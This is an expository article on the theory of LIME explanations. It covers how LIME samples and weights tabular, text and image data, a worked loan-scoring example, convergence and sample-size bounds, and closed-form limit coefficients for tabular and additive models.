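# What LIME computes on tabular, text and image data: theoretical results

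## What does LIME do, step by step?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. A user gives LIME one input, such as a loan application, a film review or a photograph, and gets back a short list of parts of that input, each with a number. In a review the parts are words, and in a photograph they are patches of pixels. Users read a positive number as a sign that the part raised the model's output, and a negative number as a sign that the part lowered it.

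Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME for the common situation where someone wants to know why a trained model gave a particular answer but can only send it inputs and read the outputs. Here f denotes this black-box model, and ξ denotes the input in question, called the instance. For a classifier, f is the predicted probability of one class, and LIME explains each class separately.

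A simple formula rarely matches a complex model everywhere, so Ribeiro and colleagues require only that it match f near ξ, which they call local fidelity. They illustrate this with a classifier that has a winding boundary between two classes. A straight line can approximate the boundary fairly well near any one point, but not along its whole length.

Ribeiro and colleagues' examples show why such explanations are useful. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high importance to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%. They also deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf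 stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

LIME is still widely used. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) counts 21,343 papers citing the original LIME paper by January 2025 and lists 48 modified versions, including ones for sound, time series and graphs. About half of the methods it covers have no public code, and new versions are often compared only with standard LIME. Among practitioners, 7 of the 15 experts interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) had worked with LIME. *Explainable AI in healthcare*, a systematic review, found it in about 11 of 36 studies.

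### The common recipe

Ribeiro and colleagues first define LIME generally, as choosing from a family of simple models the one that minimises the sum of its disagreement with f near ξ and a penalty for complexity. They then settle on linear models, and the later theory is about that case. The procedure for linear models is as follows.

1. Choose the interpretable features. LIME divides the instance into d parts that a person can recognise. Each part j gets a variable z_j, equal to 1 when an input agrees with the instance on that part and 0 when it does not. The instance itself is a row of d ones.
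2. Draw n perturbed samples x_1, …, x_n. These are artificial inputs that agree with the instance on some parts and differ from it on others.
3. Send every x_i to the model and record the output f(x_i).
4. Give each sample a weight that falls with its distance D_i from the instance: π_i = exp(−D_i² / (2ν²)).
5. Fit a linear model, the surrogate, to the recorded outputs. The fit chooses β_0, β_1, …, β_d to minimise Σ_i π_i (f(x_i) − β_0 − β_1 z_i1 − … − β_d z_id)² + λ(β_1² + … + β_d²).
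6. Show the user the largest of the coefficients β_1, …, β_d, which the theory calls interpretable coefficients.

The surrogate and the model take different inputs. A text classifier may work on word embeddings (long vectors of numbers that represent words), while the surrogate's inputs record only which words are present. This makes the explanation readable but limits what LIME can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The presence or absence of individual patches cannot explain that prediction, because the tone is a property of the whole picture.

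In step 4, the bandwidth ν sets how quickly a sample's weight falls with its distance from the instance. A sample identical to the instance in its 0/1 features has weight 1, a sample at distance ν has weight 0.61, and one at distance 3ν has weight 0.01. With a very large ν, all the weights approach 1, so near and far samples count almost equally in the fit. The 2016 paper writes σ² where the later papers write 2ν², which is only a difference in notation.

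Step 5 is a weighted ridge regression, meaning least squares with a penalty λ that pulls the coefficients towards zero. The 2016 paper instead selected K features with the Lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then fitted those K by least squares. The public code uses ridge regression with λ = 1 by default, and the theory mostly simplifies this by setting λ = 0 and leaving out feature selection. Dropping the penalty usually changes the coefficients very little, because the squared errors add up over thousands of samples and outweigh a penalty of 1 on a few dozen coefficients, unless the bandwidth is so small that most weights are close to zero.

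### Three versions

The kind of data determines what counts as a part and how LIME perturbs it. The 2016 paper covers text and images, and the tabular version came with the public code. The table shows LIME's default behaviour as the theoretical papers model it.

| | Tabular data | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| z_j = 1 means | the value in column j lies in the same bin as the instance's value | the distinct word j is still in the document | superpixel j is visible |
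| Drawing a sample | for each column, pick one of four quartile bins at random, then draw a value inside it from a truncated Gaussian | draw the number of distinct words to delete uniformly from 1 to d, then delete a random set of that size | hide each superpixel with probability 1/2 |
| Distance from the instance | Euclidean, between 0/1 vectors | cosine, between 0/1 vectors | cosine, between 0/1 vectors |

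*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes in full how LIME samples tabular data. LIME divides each numerical column into four bins at the quartiles of a training set and records the mean and standard deviation of the training values in each bin. To build a perturbed sample, it picks a bin for every column, then draws a value from a normal distribution with that bin's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges. Because LIME samples each column separately, if height and weight are correlated in the training data, the perturbed samples don't preserve that correlation, and LIME may query the model on very unlikely combinations of the two.

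The squared Euclidean distance between two 0/1 vectors is the number of places where they differ, so the tabular weight depends on how many of a sample's values fall outside the instance's bins, not on how far those values are from the instance's. Suppose the instance has an income of 62 (in thousands) and its bin runs from 45 to 70. A sample with an income of 46 then counts as matching the instance and one with 71 counts as differing, even though 71 is closer to 62.

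For text, LIME uses the words themselves as features, so it needs no bins. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) point out in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that LIME deletes every occurrence of a word it selects, so if "good" occurs ten times in a review, all ten are removed. For images, LIME first runs a segmentation algorithm that groups similar neighbouring pixels into superpixels. By default, it hides a superpixel by painting it over with its own mean colour (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*). The user usually sees the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

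For both text and images, LIME uses the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A sample missing s of its d parts is at distance 1 − √(1 − s/d) from the instance, so its weight depends only on how many parts are missing, not on which ones. At the default bandwidth for images, ν = 0.25, a sample missing a quarter of its parts has weight 0.87. The weight is 0.50 with half the parts missing and about 0.0003 with all of them missing. The default bandwidth for text is the same after adjusting for the different scaling of the distance in the code.

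The sampling schemes differ more than the table suggests. In a document with 15 distinct words, one sample in 15 lacks just a single word, so the fit includes many close neighbours. For an image with 72 superpixels, LIME hides each superpixel with probability one half, so nearly all samples have about half of them hidden and almost none have only one hidden. Tabular samples are usually even further from the instance, since each column stays in the instance's bin only one time in four. With ten columns, about one sample in a million matches the instance's bins on all of them. The word "local" in LIME's name therefore refers to the weighting, which can favour nearby samples only if LIME has drawn them.

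### A worked example with two columns

Suppose a bank's model takes an applicant's income in thousands and age in years, and returns a probability of repayment. To make the arithmetic checkable, let the model be

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.004 × income + 0.002 × age,

though LIME would have no access to this formula. The instance ξ is an applicant with an income of 62 and an age of 31, for whom f(ξ) = 0.410.

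LIME computes the bins from the training data. Suppose the quartile boundaries, including the minimum and maximum, are 12, 30, 45, 70 and 160 for income and 19, 29, 38, 52 and 80 for age. The applicant falls into the third income bin and the second age bin, so z_1 = 1 means "income between 45 and 70" and z_2 = 1 means "age between 29 and 38".

LIME next draws the perturbed samples. For one of them, it randomly picks the fourth bin for income and the first for age. If the training incomes in that fourth bin have mean 105 and standard deviation 25, LIME draws from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, cut off at 70 and 160, and gets, say, 100. The same procedure for age gives 25, so the sample is (100, 25). Both its interpretable features are 0, and the model returns 0.550. LIME draws 5,000 samples by default, but six are enough to show how it works, and the one above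 is the fourth. The bandwidth here is ν = 1, close to the value of about 1.06 that the LIME package's documentation gives for two columns.

| Sample | Income | Age | z_1 | z_2 | f(x) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 33 | 1 | 1 | 0.386 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 60 | 65 | 1 | 0 | 0.470 | 0.607 |
| 3 | 25 | 35 | 0 | 1 | 0.270 | 0.607 |
| 4 | 100 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0.550 | 0.368 |
| 5 | 40 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0.350 | 0.368 |
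| 6 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.260 | 0.368 |

The weights are exp(0), exp(−1/2) and exp(−1), for zero, one and two columns outside the instance's bins. From here on the incomes and ages play no part. With λ = 0, the regression looks for the three numbers that minimise

1.000 (0.386 − β_0 − β_1 − β_2)² + 0.607 (0.470 − β_0 − β_1)² + 0.607 (0.270 − β_0 − β_2)² + 0.368 [(0.550 − β_0)² + (0.350 − β_0)² + (0.260 − β_0)²].

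The solution is β_0 = 0.381, β_1 = 0.099 and β_2 = −0.101. In LIME's explanation, an income between 45 and 70 raises the prediction for this applicant by about 0.10, and an age between 29 and 38 lowers it by about the same amount. The surrogate's prediction for this applicant is the sum of the three coefficients, 0.380, compared with the model's 0.410.

The second coefficient is negative even though the model's output rises with age. This is partly due to chance, since the third sample pairs a matching age with a very low income. But the coefficient would still be negative however many samples LIME drew, because the surrogate compares the applicant's age bin with the other three bins, and people in those bins are older on average.

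### What is LIME estimating?

The income coefficient of 0.099 depends on the model, the random samples and LIME's settings. If the fourth sample's income had been 150 instead of 100, still in the same bin, the coefficients would have been 0.065 and −0.135. With the original six samples, halving the bandwidth gives 0.108 and −0.092. Restoring the default penalty λ = 1 instead shrinks the coefficients to 0.037 and −0.038, though the penalty would have almost no effect with thousands of samples. Different bin boundaries would change the 0/1 columns, and therefore what the regression estimates.

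Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations are faithful. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on product reviews so that each prediction used at most ten known features, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. This is good evidence that LIME tends to select the right words. The test did not measure the accuracy of the coefficients' sizes or signs, which users read off the bar chart.

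Damien Garreau and Ulrike von Luxburg studied that problem in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), the first theoretical analysis of LIME. As the number of samples grows, the sampling noise shrinks and LIME's coefficients approach the fixed vector they estimate, the limit explanation β^f. This vector still combines the effects of the model f, the instance ξ and the settings, but a formula in terms of all three can separate them. Garreau and von Luxburg derive the formula for models that a person can already explain, such as a linear function or a shallow decision tree, and check whether LIME's answer makes sense there. They argue that a method that fails on a linear model gives little reason to trust it on a deep network.

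## Why do the coefficients settle, and how many samples does that take?

LIME's regression depends on the perturbed samples only through a small set of averages. As LIME draws more samples, those averages approach fixed values, and so do the coefficients. All the papers in this line of work build on this. Garreau and von Luxburg give the full argument in their second paper on tabular data, with a bound on how many samples are enough.

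### From the regression to its limit

Put the 0/1 features in a table Z with one row per perturbed sample. Each row starts with a 1 for the intercept and continues with z_i1, …, z_id. Let W be the diagonal matrix of the weights and y the column of the model's outputs. With no ridge penalty, the weighted squared error is smallest where its derivatives are zero, which gives the equation ZᵀWZβ = ZᵀWy. Its solution is

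β̂ = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ ZᵀWy,

where the hat marks coefficients that come from a finite number of samples. Now divide both ZᵀWZ and ZᵀWy by n. The solution stays the same, because the two factors of n cancel, but every entry is now an average over the samples. The theory writes Σ̂ for the averaged matrix and Γ̂ for the averaged vector, so that β̂ = Σ̂⁻¹Γ̂. The entries of Σ̂ are the averages of π, π z_j and π z_j z_k, and those of Γ̂ are the averages of π f(x) and π z_j f(x).

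In the worked example with two columns and six samples, the average weight was 0.553, but with unlimited samples it would be 0.497. The entry of Σ̂ for samples that match both of the applicant's bins was 1/6, because one of the six samples did, but its limit is 1/16. Six samples are too few for these averages to be close to their limits, so the coefficients computed from them are also off.

LIME draws its samples independently and from the same distribution, so the law of large numbers applies to each entry. Σ̂ approaches a fixed matrix Σ, and Γ̂ approaches a fixed vector Γ. If Σ is invertible, the coefficients approach

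β^f = Σ⁻¹Γ.

The argument assumes that the model's output is bounded on the region LIME samples. Probabilities are always bounded. For tabular data, LIME samples from a finite box between the smallest and largest training values, where almost any model is bounded. The instance must also lie inside that box.

Σ contains only weights and 0/1 features, so it depends on LIME's settings and the number of features. Only Γ depends on the model. To find the limit explanation of a new kind of model, one computes the d + 1 expectations in Γ and multiplies by a matrix that is the same for every model.

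### Why Σ has a simple inverse

A formula for the inverse of a general matrix of this size would be too messy to interpret, but LIME's sampling schemes produce matrices with very regular patterns.

For tabular data the reason is independence. LIME picks the bin for each column separately, and the weight is a product with one factor per column: 1 if the column matches the instance's bin and e^(−1/(2ν²)) if it doesn't. The average of one such factor is

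c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p) e^(−1/(2ν²)),

where p is the number of bins. Expectations of products of independent quantities are products of expectations, so E[π] = c^d, E[π z_j] = c^(d−1)/p and E[π z_j z_k] = c^(d−2)/p². In the two-column example c is 0.705, and the three values are 0.497, 0.176 and 0.0625. Eliminating the intercept from Σ leaves, up to a constant, the covariance matrix of the features. Independent features have zero covariance, so this matrix is diagonal, and inverting it only means inverting the d numbers on the diagonal. As a result, the coefficient for column j depends on just two entries of Γ, namely E[π f(x)] and E[π z_j f(x)].

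Text and images lack this product structure because the cosine weight depends on the total number of missing parts. For text, the deletions are also dependent, since LIME first draws how many words to delete. But in both cases the features are exchangeable, meaning that swapping two words or two superpixels changes neither the probability of a sample nor its weight. E[π z_j] is therefore the same for every j and E[π z_j z_k] the same for every pair, so Σ contains only three different numbers, however many features there are. Its inverse has the same kind of pattern. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023), which proposes a modified LIME, uses this symmetry for a surrogate without an intercept. In that case Σ has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else, and a standard identity, the Sherman–Morrison formula, gives its inverse in one line.

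### The model that LIME explains is an average

The weight π and the features z_j depend on a perturbed sample only through its 0/1 vector z. This has a consequence for Γ. Let

g(z) = E[f(x) | z]

be the average output of the model over all perturbed samples that share the vector z. Then E[π z_j f(x)] = E[π z_j g(z)], and Γ doesn't change when g replaces f. Neither does the limit explanation. Two models with the same g get the same β^f, however much they differ on individual inputs.

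Suppose two versions of the bank's model differ only for applicants in the income bin from 45 to 70. The first gives all of them a repayment probability of 0.6. The second gives 0.9 to those with incomes above 57, the median of the incomes that LIME draws in the bin, and 0.3 to those below. LIME's limit explanation is the same for both models. Yet the applicant with an income of 62 gets 0.6 from the first and 0.9 from the second, and under the second a fall in income of 6 would lower the score to 0.3. Drawing more samples won't reveal this difference, because the limit explanation is itself defined by averaging over the bin.

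For text and images under the default settings, z determines the perturbed input completely, because it specifies which words LIME deletes or which superpixels it paints over. So g(z) is the model's output on that input, and LIME gets at most 2^d different outputs from the model.

The limit explanation is also the best linear approximation to g. The expected weighted error of a surrogate splits into two parts:

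E[π (f(x) − β_0 − Σ_j β_j z_j)²] = E[π (f(x) − g(z))²] + E[π (g(z) − β_0 − Σ_j β_j z_j)²].

Here Σ_j is a sum over the features. The cross term drops out because f(x) − g(z) averages to zero for every z. The first term on the right measures how much the model's output varies among samples with the same z. It does not depend on β, so minimising the total gives a weighted linear fit to g. If g is linear in the z_j, the coefficients describe g exactly. If the features interact in g, some error remains however many samples LIME draws. So when two runs of LIME agree closely, the sampling noise is small, but the surrogate may still be a poor fit.

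### Explanations add up

Γ is an expectation of the model's output multiplied by things that don't involve the model. If two models f and h are added together, their Γ vectors add too, and so do their limit explanations:

β^(f+h) = β^f + β^h.

Multiplying a model by a constant likewise multiplies its explanation by that constant. For a random forest, whose prediction is the average of its trees' predictions, the limit explanation is the average of the trees' explanations. This linearity makes the later calculations manageable, because a formula for one rectangular region on which a tree is constant leads to a formula for the tree, and then to one for the forest. To check the property, Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME repeatedly on two bell-shaped functions and on their sum. The average explanations added up as the formula predicts.

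A classifier's class probabilities sum to 1, and the explanation of a constant model is an intercept with zeros elsewhere. Each feature's coefficients therefore sum to zero across the classes. With two classes, a feature's coefficient for one class is the negative of its coefficient for the other, so explaining both gives no new information.

Additivity applies to whatever output LIME receives. Many boosted-tree classifiers add up their trees on the log-odds scale and convert the total to a probability. A user who sends LIME the probabilities can't add up the trees' explanations, because the conversion is not linear. Selecting features before the fit also breaks additivity, because the selection depends on the model's outputs. The ridge penalty preserves additivity, because on a fixed set of samples, ridge coefficients are still a linear function of the outputs.

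Additivity also shows what happens when a model changes slightly. The difference between two explanations is the explanation of the difference f − h, which is small if the models nearly agree. For tabular data, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that

‖β^f − β^h‖ ≤ √(d(9d + 4p²)) · e^(1/(2ν²)) / (p − 1) · max|f − h|,

where the maximum runs over the whole box that LIME samples. Suppose a bank retrains a model with ten columns and no prediction in that box moves by more than 0.01. With four bins and the default bandwidth of √(0.75d), the factor in front of the maximum is about 14, so the whole vector of coefficients moves by at most 0.14. An intermediate step of the proof limits each single coefficient to a change of 0.029.

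This bound is reassuring when the models differ by numerical noise or a light retraining. It is less useful when they agree on nearly all inputs but differ sharply on a few, because one large disagreement anywhere in the box makes the maximum difference, and therefore the bound, large. The explanation may still change very little if LIME rarely samples the inputs where the models differ.

### How many samples are enough?

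The law of large numbers guarantees convergence but doesn't give its speed. For that, the papers prove bounds of a common form: if n exceeds some number, the distance between β̂ and β^f is below ε with probability at least 1 − η. Garreau and von Luxburg's bound for tabular data is the larger of two expressions. At the default bandwidth with ten columns, the larger one is

n ≥ 2¹⁵ C² d⁷ p⁸ e^(2/ν²) log(8d/η) / (c^(4d) ε²),

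where C is the largest absolute value of the model's output.

For d = 10 columns, p = 4 bins, an output between −1 and 1, a tolerated error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the bound is about 1.5 × 10²⁰ samples. Querying the model that many times would take nearly five million years at a million queries per second.

In experiments, LIME's default of 5,000 samples is plenty. Garreau and von Luxburg tested a linear model and a Gaussian kernel (a smooth bump around one point), each with 10 and with 20 features, and ran LIME 100 times on each at the default bandwidth. In all four cases the coefficients clustered around the theoretical values. Ordinary regression theory leads to a similar conclusion. At this bandwidth the weights lie between 0.51 and 1, so the fit is close to an unweighted one. With n samples, the standard error of a coefficient is then roughly s/√(n × 3/16), where s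 is the typical size of the surrogate's errors. For s = 0.2 and 5,000 samples, the standard error is about 0.007. A few hundred samples would usually keep the error of the whole coefficient vector below 0.1.

The bounds for other kinds of data grow even faster. All of them also contain the factor 1/ε² and a logarithm, which the table omits.

| Setting | Sufficient n grows like | Size of the exponential factors |
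|---|---|---|
| Tabular | d⁷ p⁸ e^(2/ν²) / c^(4d) | about 9.5 for ten columns at the default bandwidth |
| Text | d⁹ e^(10/ν²) | about 3 × 10⁶⁹ at ν = 0.25 |
| Images | d⁷ e^(4/ν²) | about 6 × 10²⁷ at ν = 0.25 |
| Images, distance = number of hidden superpixels | d⁵ 2^(4d) e^(2/ν²) | about 7 × 10⁵¹ for 20 superpixels at ν = 0.18 |

Mardaoui and Garreau's bound for text and Garreau and Mardaoui's bound for images are so large at the default bandwidth that they are useful only for proving convergence. The tabular bound is better because the default bandwidth grows with the number of columns, which keeps c^(4d) from shrinking towards zero. With a small fixed bandwidth, the tabular bound deteriorates too, and Garreau and von Luxburg consider it hard to use when ν is below 1 and there are more than about ten columns.

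### Why the bounds are so loose

The proof for tabular data tracks how errors in Σ̂ and Γ̂ carry over to the coefficients. Its central inequality is

‖β̂ − β^f‖ ≤ 2 ‖Σ⁻¹‖ ‖Γ̂ − Γ‖ + 2 ‖Σ⁻¹‖² ‖Γ‖ ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖,

where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The last term causes most of the trouble. Halving the error in Σ̂ takes four times as many samples, so anything that multiplies this error enters n squared, and ‖Σ⁻¹‖², which is already a square, enters as a fourth power. The proof replaces ‖Σ⁻¹‖ by an upper bound proportional to dp², which contributes d⁴p⁸ to n. The bound on ‖Γ‖ contributes another factor of d, and the inequality that controls Σ̂ contributes d². This is where d⁷p⁸ comes from.

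In the example with ten columns, the upper bound on ‖Σ⁻¹‖ is about 794, while the true value is about 15. Because the bound is raised to the fourth power, this gap alone makes the calculated number of samples nearly eight million times larger. Garreau and von Luxburg mention a sharper estimate for the default weights, with d + p in place of dp², but keep the cruder one because it also covers other weighting schemes.

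With the true value of ‖Σ⁻¹‖, the bound would still be about 2 × 10¹³, so it must be loose for other reasons too. The proof bounds the random averages with Hoeffding-type inequalities, which use only the range of a random quantity. If a quantity could reach 1 but almost always stays near 0.2, the inequality still allows for the full range. For the vector Γ̂, the proof also limits the error in each coordinate to a fraction 1/(d + 1) of the total, although independent errors combine to much less than their sum.

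The inequality above also treats the errors in Σ̂ and Γ̂ as if they could always reinforce each other, but they come from the same samples and partly cancel. For example, least squares recovers a constant model exactly from any samples for which the regression has a unique solution, since an intercept fits every output perfectly. The bound for a constant model with output 1 is still 1.5 × 10²⁰.

### Building the weights into the sampling

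Tan and colleagues argue that slow convergence is a real problem for image LIME and not just a weakness of the proofs. Their remedy is to draw samples in proportion to their weights instead of drawing them evenly and weighting them afterwards. Under their version of the weights, this means keeping each superpixel independently with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), where σ² = 2ν², and giving every sample weight 1. Without a penalty, both procedures have the same limit. The new one, which they call GLIME-Binomial, has a sample-size bound of order d⁵e^(4/σ²), without the factor 2^(4d) that appears in their bound for standard LIME. (The theorem in the paper's main text prints a larger bound for LIME, with d⁹2^(8d)e^(8/σ²), but the proof in the appendix gives the smaller one in the table.)

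The two theorems give numbers of samples that are enough, but neither shows that fewer would fail, so they don't establish the paper's conclusion that LIME needs exponentially more samples. The factor 2^(4d) is also partly an artifact of the proof. It comes from a lower bound on the difference between the diagonal and off-diagonal entries of Σ, and this bound is far below the true value when the bandwidth is wide. With 40 superpixels and σ = 5, the difference is 0.11, but the bound is about 10⁻¹². For very narrow bandwidths, the bound is much closer to the true difference.

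The GLIME experiments provide more direct evidence. They tested each method on 100 ImageNet photographs with the image classifier ResNet18, using ten random seeds, and compared the 20 highest-ranked superpixels from each run. The score was the number of superpixels that two runs shared, divided by the number that appeared in either. At σ = 0.25, LIME scored about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, so two runs shared about 11 of their top 20. GLIME-Binomial scored 0.95 with only 128 samples.

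In this comparison, Tan and colleagues measure distance by the number of hidden superpixels, whereas the default code uses the cosine distance. With 20 superpixels, half of them hidden, and σ = 0.25, their formula gives a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, while the default weight for the same sample is 0.50. Their result therefore concerns a far narrower weighting than the one most users of image LIME get. GLIME-Binomial's high score at this setting is also hard to interpret. By the formula above, it hides a given superpixel about once in nine million draws. With 40 superpixels and 1,024 samples, only about one run in 200 would hide anything. The other runs would query the model only on the original photograph, so agreement between them doesn't show that the explanation is good.

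At σ = 5, where the weights are fairly even, GLIME-Binomial scored 0.66 with 1,024 samples, or about 16 shared superpixels out of 20. A ranking can still change after the coefficients are close to their limits, because a small error can swap two superpixels with nearly equal values. For users who care about the order, running LIME several times shows which differences persist.

### Is there a minimum number of queries?

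All the bounds so far are upper bounds. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, approach the problem from below and ask how few queries any method of this type could manage with. They treat the explanation as a message and each query as one use of a noisy communication channel. If k of d features matter and every choice of k is equally likely, then identifying the right set takes log₂(d choose k) bits of information, or roughly k log₂(d/k). If one query supplies at most C_max bits, the number of queries T must satisfy

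T > (k / C_max) log₂(d/k).

The condition for recovering all d coefficients instead, each between −B and B and to a resolution δ, is T > (d / C_max) log₂(B/δ). When the required information exceeds what the channel can carry, the probability of error provably tends to 1 for every method of choosing queries and analysing the answers.

Identifying which 5 of an image's 72 superpixels matter requires log₂ C(72, 5) ≈ 23.7 bits. In this model, a query supplies at most ½ log₂(1 + S) bits, where S is the variance of the signal divided by that of the noise. If S is 15, each query supplies at most 2 bits, so at least 12 queries are necessary. If signal and noise are equally strong (S = 1), the minimum is 48. LIME normally sends a thousand or more queries, so these limits don't restrict its everyday use.

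The limits rest on strong assumptions. Karakaya and Ercetin assume that a true linear explanation exists, with exactly k nonzero coefficients in the sparse case, and they count a run as successful only if it finds exactly the right set. The limit explanation β^f needs no such assumption, and for a complex model all its coefficients may be nonzero. Karakaya and Ercetin also treat the part of the model that a linear function can't capture as Gaussian noise, which they say gives a lower bound on the channel's capacity. Proving impossibility requires an upper bound, so for a real, deterministic model with interactions the formulas are better read as a guide than as a strict minimum.

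The experiments show how far practical methods are from the ideal under these assumptions. With 12 features, 2 of which mattered, an exhaustive search over all 66 pairs began to succeed close to the theoretical threshold. The Lasso needed more queries, and ordinary least squares needed the most. Another test kept the number of queries at 300 while dividing a photograph into more and more superpixels. The model being explained was an artificial one that added up the brightness of a face. The recovered explanation matched the truth well while the number of superpixels was far below 150, but the match collapsed as the number approached 300. A regression with about as many unknowns as observations is unstable in any application, so this part of the result doesn't depend on the channel analogy. LIME therefore needs more samples when the segmentation is finer.

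## What does LIME compute on tabular data?

For tabular data, the limit explanation β^f = Σ⁻¹Γ has a short closed form, because the coefficient of column j depends on only two entries of Γ. The formula is the main theorem of Garreau and von Luxburg's second paper. It holds for numerical columns when the model is bounded, the instance lies inside the box that LIME samples from, and there is no ridge penalty.

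### The formula

As before, p is the number of bins per column, and the average factor that one column contributes to the weight is

c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p) e^(−1/(2ν²)).

As the number of samples grows, the coefficient of column j settles on

β_j^f = c^(−d) { −pc/(pc − 1) · E[π f(x)] + p²c²/(pc − 1) · E[π z_j f(x)] }.

The expectations are averages over LIME's perturbed samples x. E[π f(x)] is the average of the model's output times the sample's weight. E[π z_j f(x)] is the same average, except that samples outside the instance's bin in column j count as zero. Dividing by c^d, the average weight of a whole sample, removes the scale of the weights. The two fractions depend only on the number of bins and the bandwidth. With four bins, ten columns and the default bandwidth √(0.75d), c is 0.952 and the fractions, with their signs, are −1.36 and 5.16.

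The intercept settles on

β_0^f = c^(−d) { (1 + d/(pc − 1)) · E[π f(x)] − pc/(pc − 1) · Σ_j E[π z_j f(x)] }.

LIME's bar chart omits the intercept, but the intercept affects whether the surrogate agrees with the model at the instance being explained.

### A difference of two averages

The formula is easier to interpret when the bandwidth is very large. All the weights then approach 1, and so does c. A sample lands in the instance's bin in column j with probability 1/p, so E[z_j f(x)] is 1/p times the average output over the samples that do. Call that average A. The coefficient becomes

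β_j^f → p/(p − 1) · (A − E[f(x)]).

Let B be the average output over the samples that fall outside the instance's bin in column j. The overall average is then E[f(x)] = A/p + (1 − 1/p)B. Subtracting this from A leaves (1 − 1/p)(A − B), and the factor p/(p − 1) cancels the 1 − 1/p. The coefficient is therefore A − B, the model's average output when column j is in the instance's bin minus its average output when it is not.

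The same holds at any bandwidth if A and B are weighted averages. Samples that match the instance in column j then hold a share 1/(pc) of the total weight, and repeating the calculation with 1/(pc) in place of 1/p turns the theorem into

β_j^f = A_π − B_π

exactly, where the subscript marks the weighting. This is what ordinary regression theory would suggest. A regression on a single 0/1 variable gives the difference between two group averages, and adding further variables that are independent of the first doesn't change its coefficient. LIME's weight is a product with one factor per column, so the columns stay independent after weighting.

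All samples in a given group have the same weight factor from column j, so that factor drops out of the group's average. The bandwidth can therefore change the coefficient of column j only by changing how heavily different values of the other columns are weighted. At the default bandwidth with ten columns, the fit is nearly unweighted, so A_π and B_π average the model's output over almost the whole range of the training data in the other nine columns. When LIME explains one loan applicant's score, the income coefficient mostly describes how being in that applicant's income bin affects the model's score across applicants of all kinds.

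The theorem does not cover categorical columns, but the same argument applies to them. Patel (2026) notes in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that LIME draws a category according to its frequency in the training data. The draw is still independent of the other columns. The coefficient is again a difference of two averages, and common categories have more weight in the second.

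### Columns that the model ignores

An explanation should give a weight of zero to any column the model doesn't use. LIME's explanations do this under its sampling scheme, regardless of how the model uses the other columns.

Suppose f uses only s of the d columns, and let G be the expectation of f(x) times the weight factors of those s columns. Each of the d − s unused columns is independent of everything in G and contributes its average factor c, so

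E[π f(x)] = c^(d−s) G.

If j is one of the unused columns, then in E[π z_j f(x)] its contribution is 1/p instead of c. It matches the instance's bin with probability 1/p, has factor 1 when it does, and counts as zero otherwise. Hence

E[π z_j f(x)] = c^(d−s−1) G / p.

In the theorem, β_j^f is proportional to pc · E[π z_j f(x)] − E[π f(x)]. Substituting the two results gives c^(d−s) G − c^(d−s) G = 0.

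The proof assumes nothing about the shape of f, but it relies on LIME sampling features independently. Suppose postcode and income are strongly correlated in the bank's training data, and the model uses only income. The two features are uncorrelated in LIME's samples, so postcode still gets a limit coefficient of zero, which is correct because the model ignores postcode.

With finitely many samples, LIME gives the columns a model ignores small nonzero coefficients instead of exact zeros. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a kernel ridge regression (a smooth model built from bumps around the training points) on chemical measurements of wines and withheld six columns from it. Over repeated runs, LIME's coefficients for those six scattered around zero. But a coefficient of zero does not prove that the model ignores the column.

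### Additive models

An additive model is a sum of functions of one column each, f(x) = f_1(x_1) + … + f_d(x_d). Examples include linear regression and generalised additive models, which fit a curve for each variable. For an additive model, the difference of averages for column j depends only on f_j. Any other column k is independent of column j, so f_k has the same weighted average in both groups and cancels.

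Let M(b) be the average of f_j over the values LIME draws in bin b, and let b* be the instance's bin. Garreau and von Luxburg's proposition for additive models still contains the bandwidth:

β_j^f = pc/(pc − 1) · (M(b*) − C/c), with C = (1/p) · (M(b*) + wR).

Here w = e^(−1/(2ν²)) is the weight factor for a column that doesn't match, and R is the sum of M(b) over the other p − 1 bins. Since pc = 1 + (p − 1)w, the bracket equals

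M(b*) − (M(b*) + wR) / (1 + (p − 1)w) = w((p − 1)M(b*) − R) / (pc).

The factor in front is pc/((p − 1)w). Multiplying the two cancels both pc and w, which leaves

β_j^f = M(b*) − R/(p − 1).

The coefficient is the average of f_j in the instance's bin minus its average over the other bins, whatever the bandwidth. The bandwidth cancels exactly because the weights depend only on the number of mismatched bins. *Explaining the Explainer* analysed an earlier variant in which the weights fall with the Euclidean distance between the values themselves, and the bandwidth stays in the result.

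Each column can therefore produce only p different coefficients, one for each bin. With ten columns and four bins per column, LIME's coefficients for a given model can approach at most 40 values in total. The p coefficients for a column sum to zero, because each bin's average enters the sum once with a plus sign and p − 1 times with the factor −1/(p − 1). Unless the bin averages are all equal, some bins get positive coefficients and others negative ones.

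For f_j(x) = x² and training values spread evenly between −10 and 10, the coefficient is +33.3 in each of the two outer bins and −33.3 in each of the two inner bins. The coefficient measures how high the function is in the bin, not its slope, so instances at −6 and 6 get the same coefficient even though the function is decreasing at −6 and increasing at 6.

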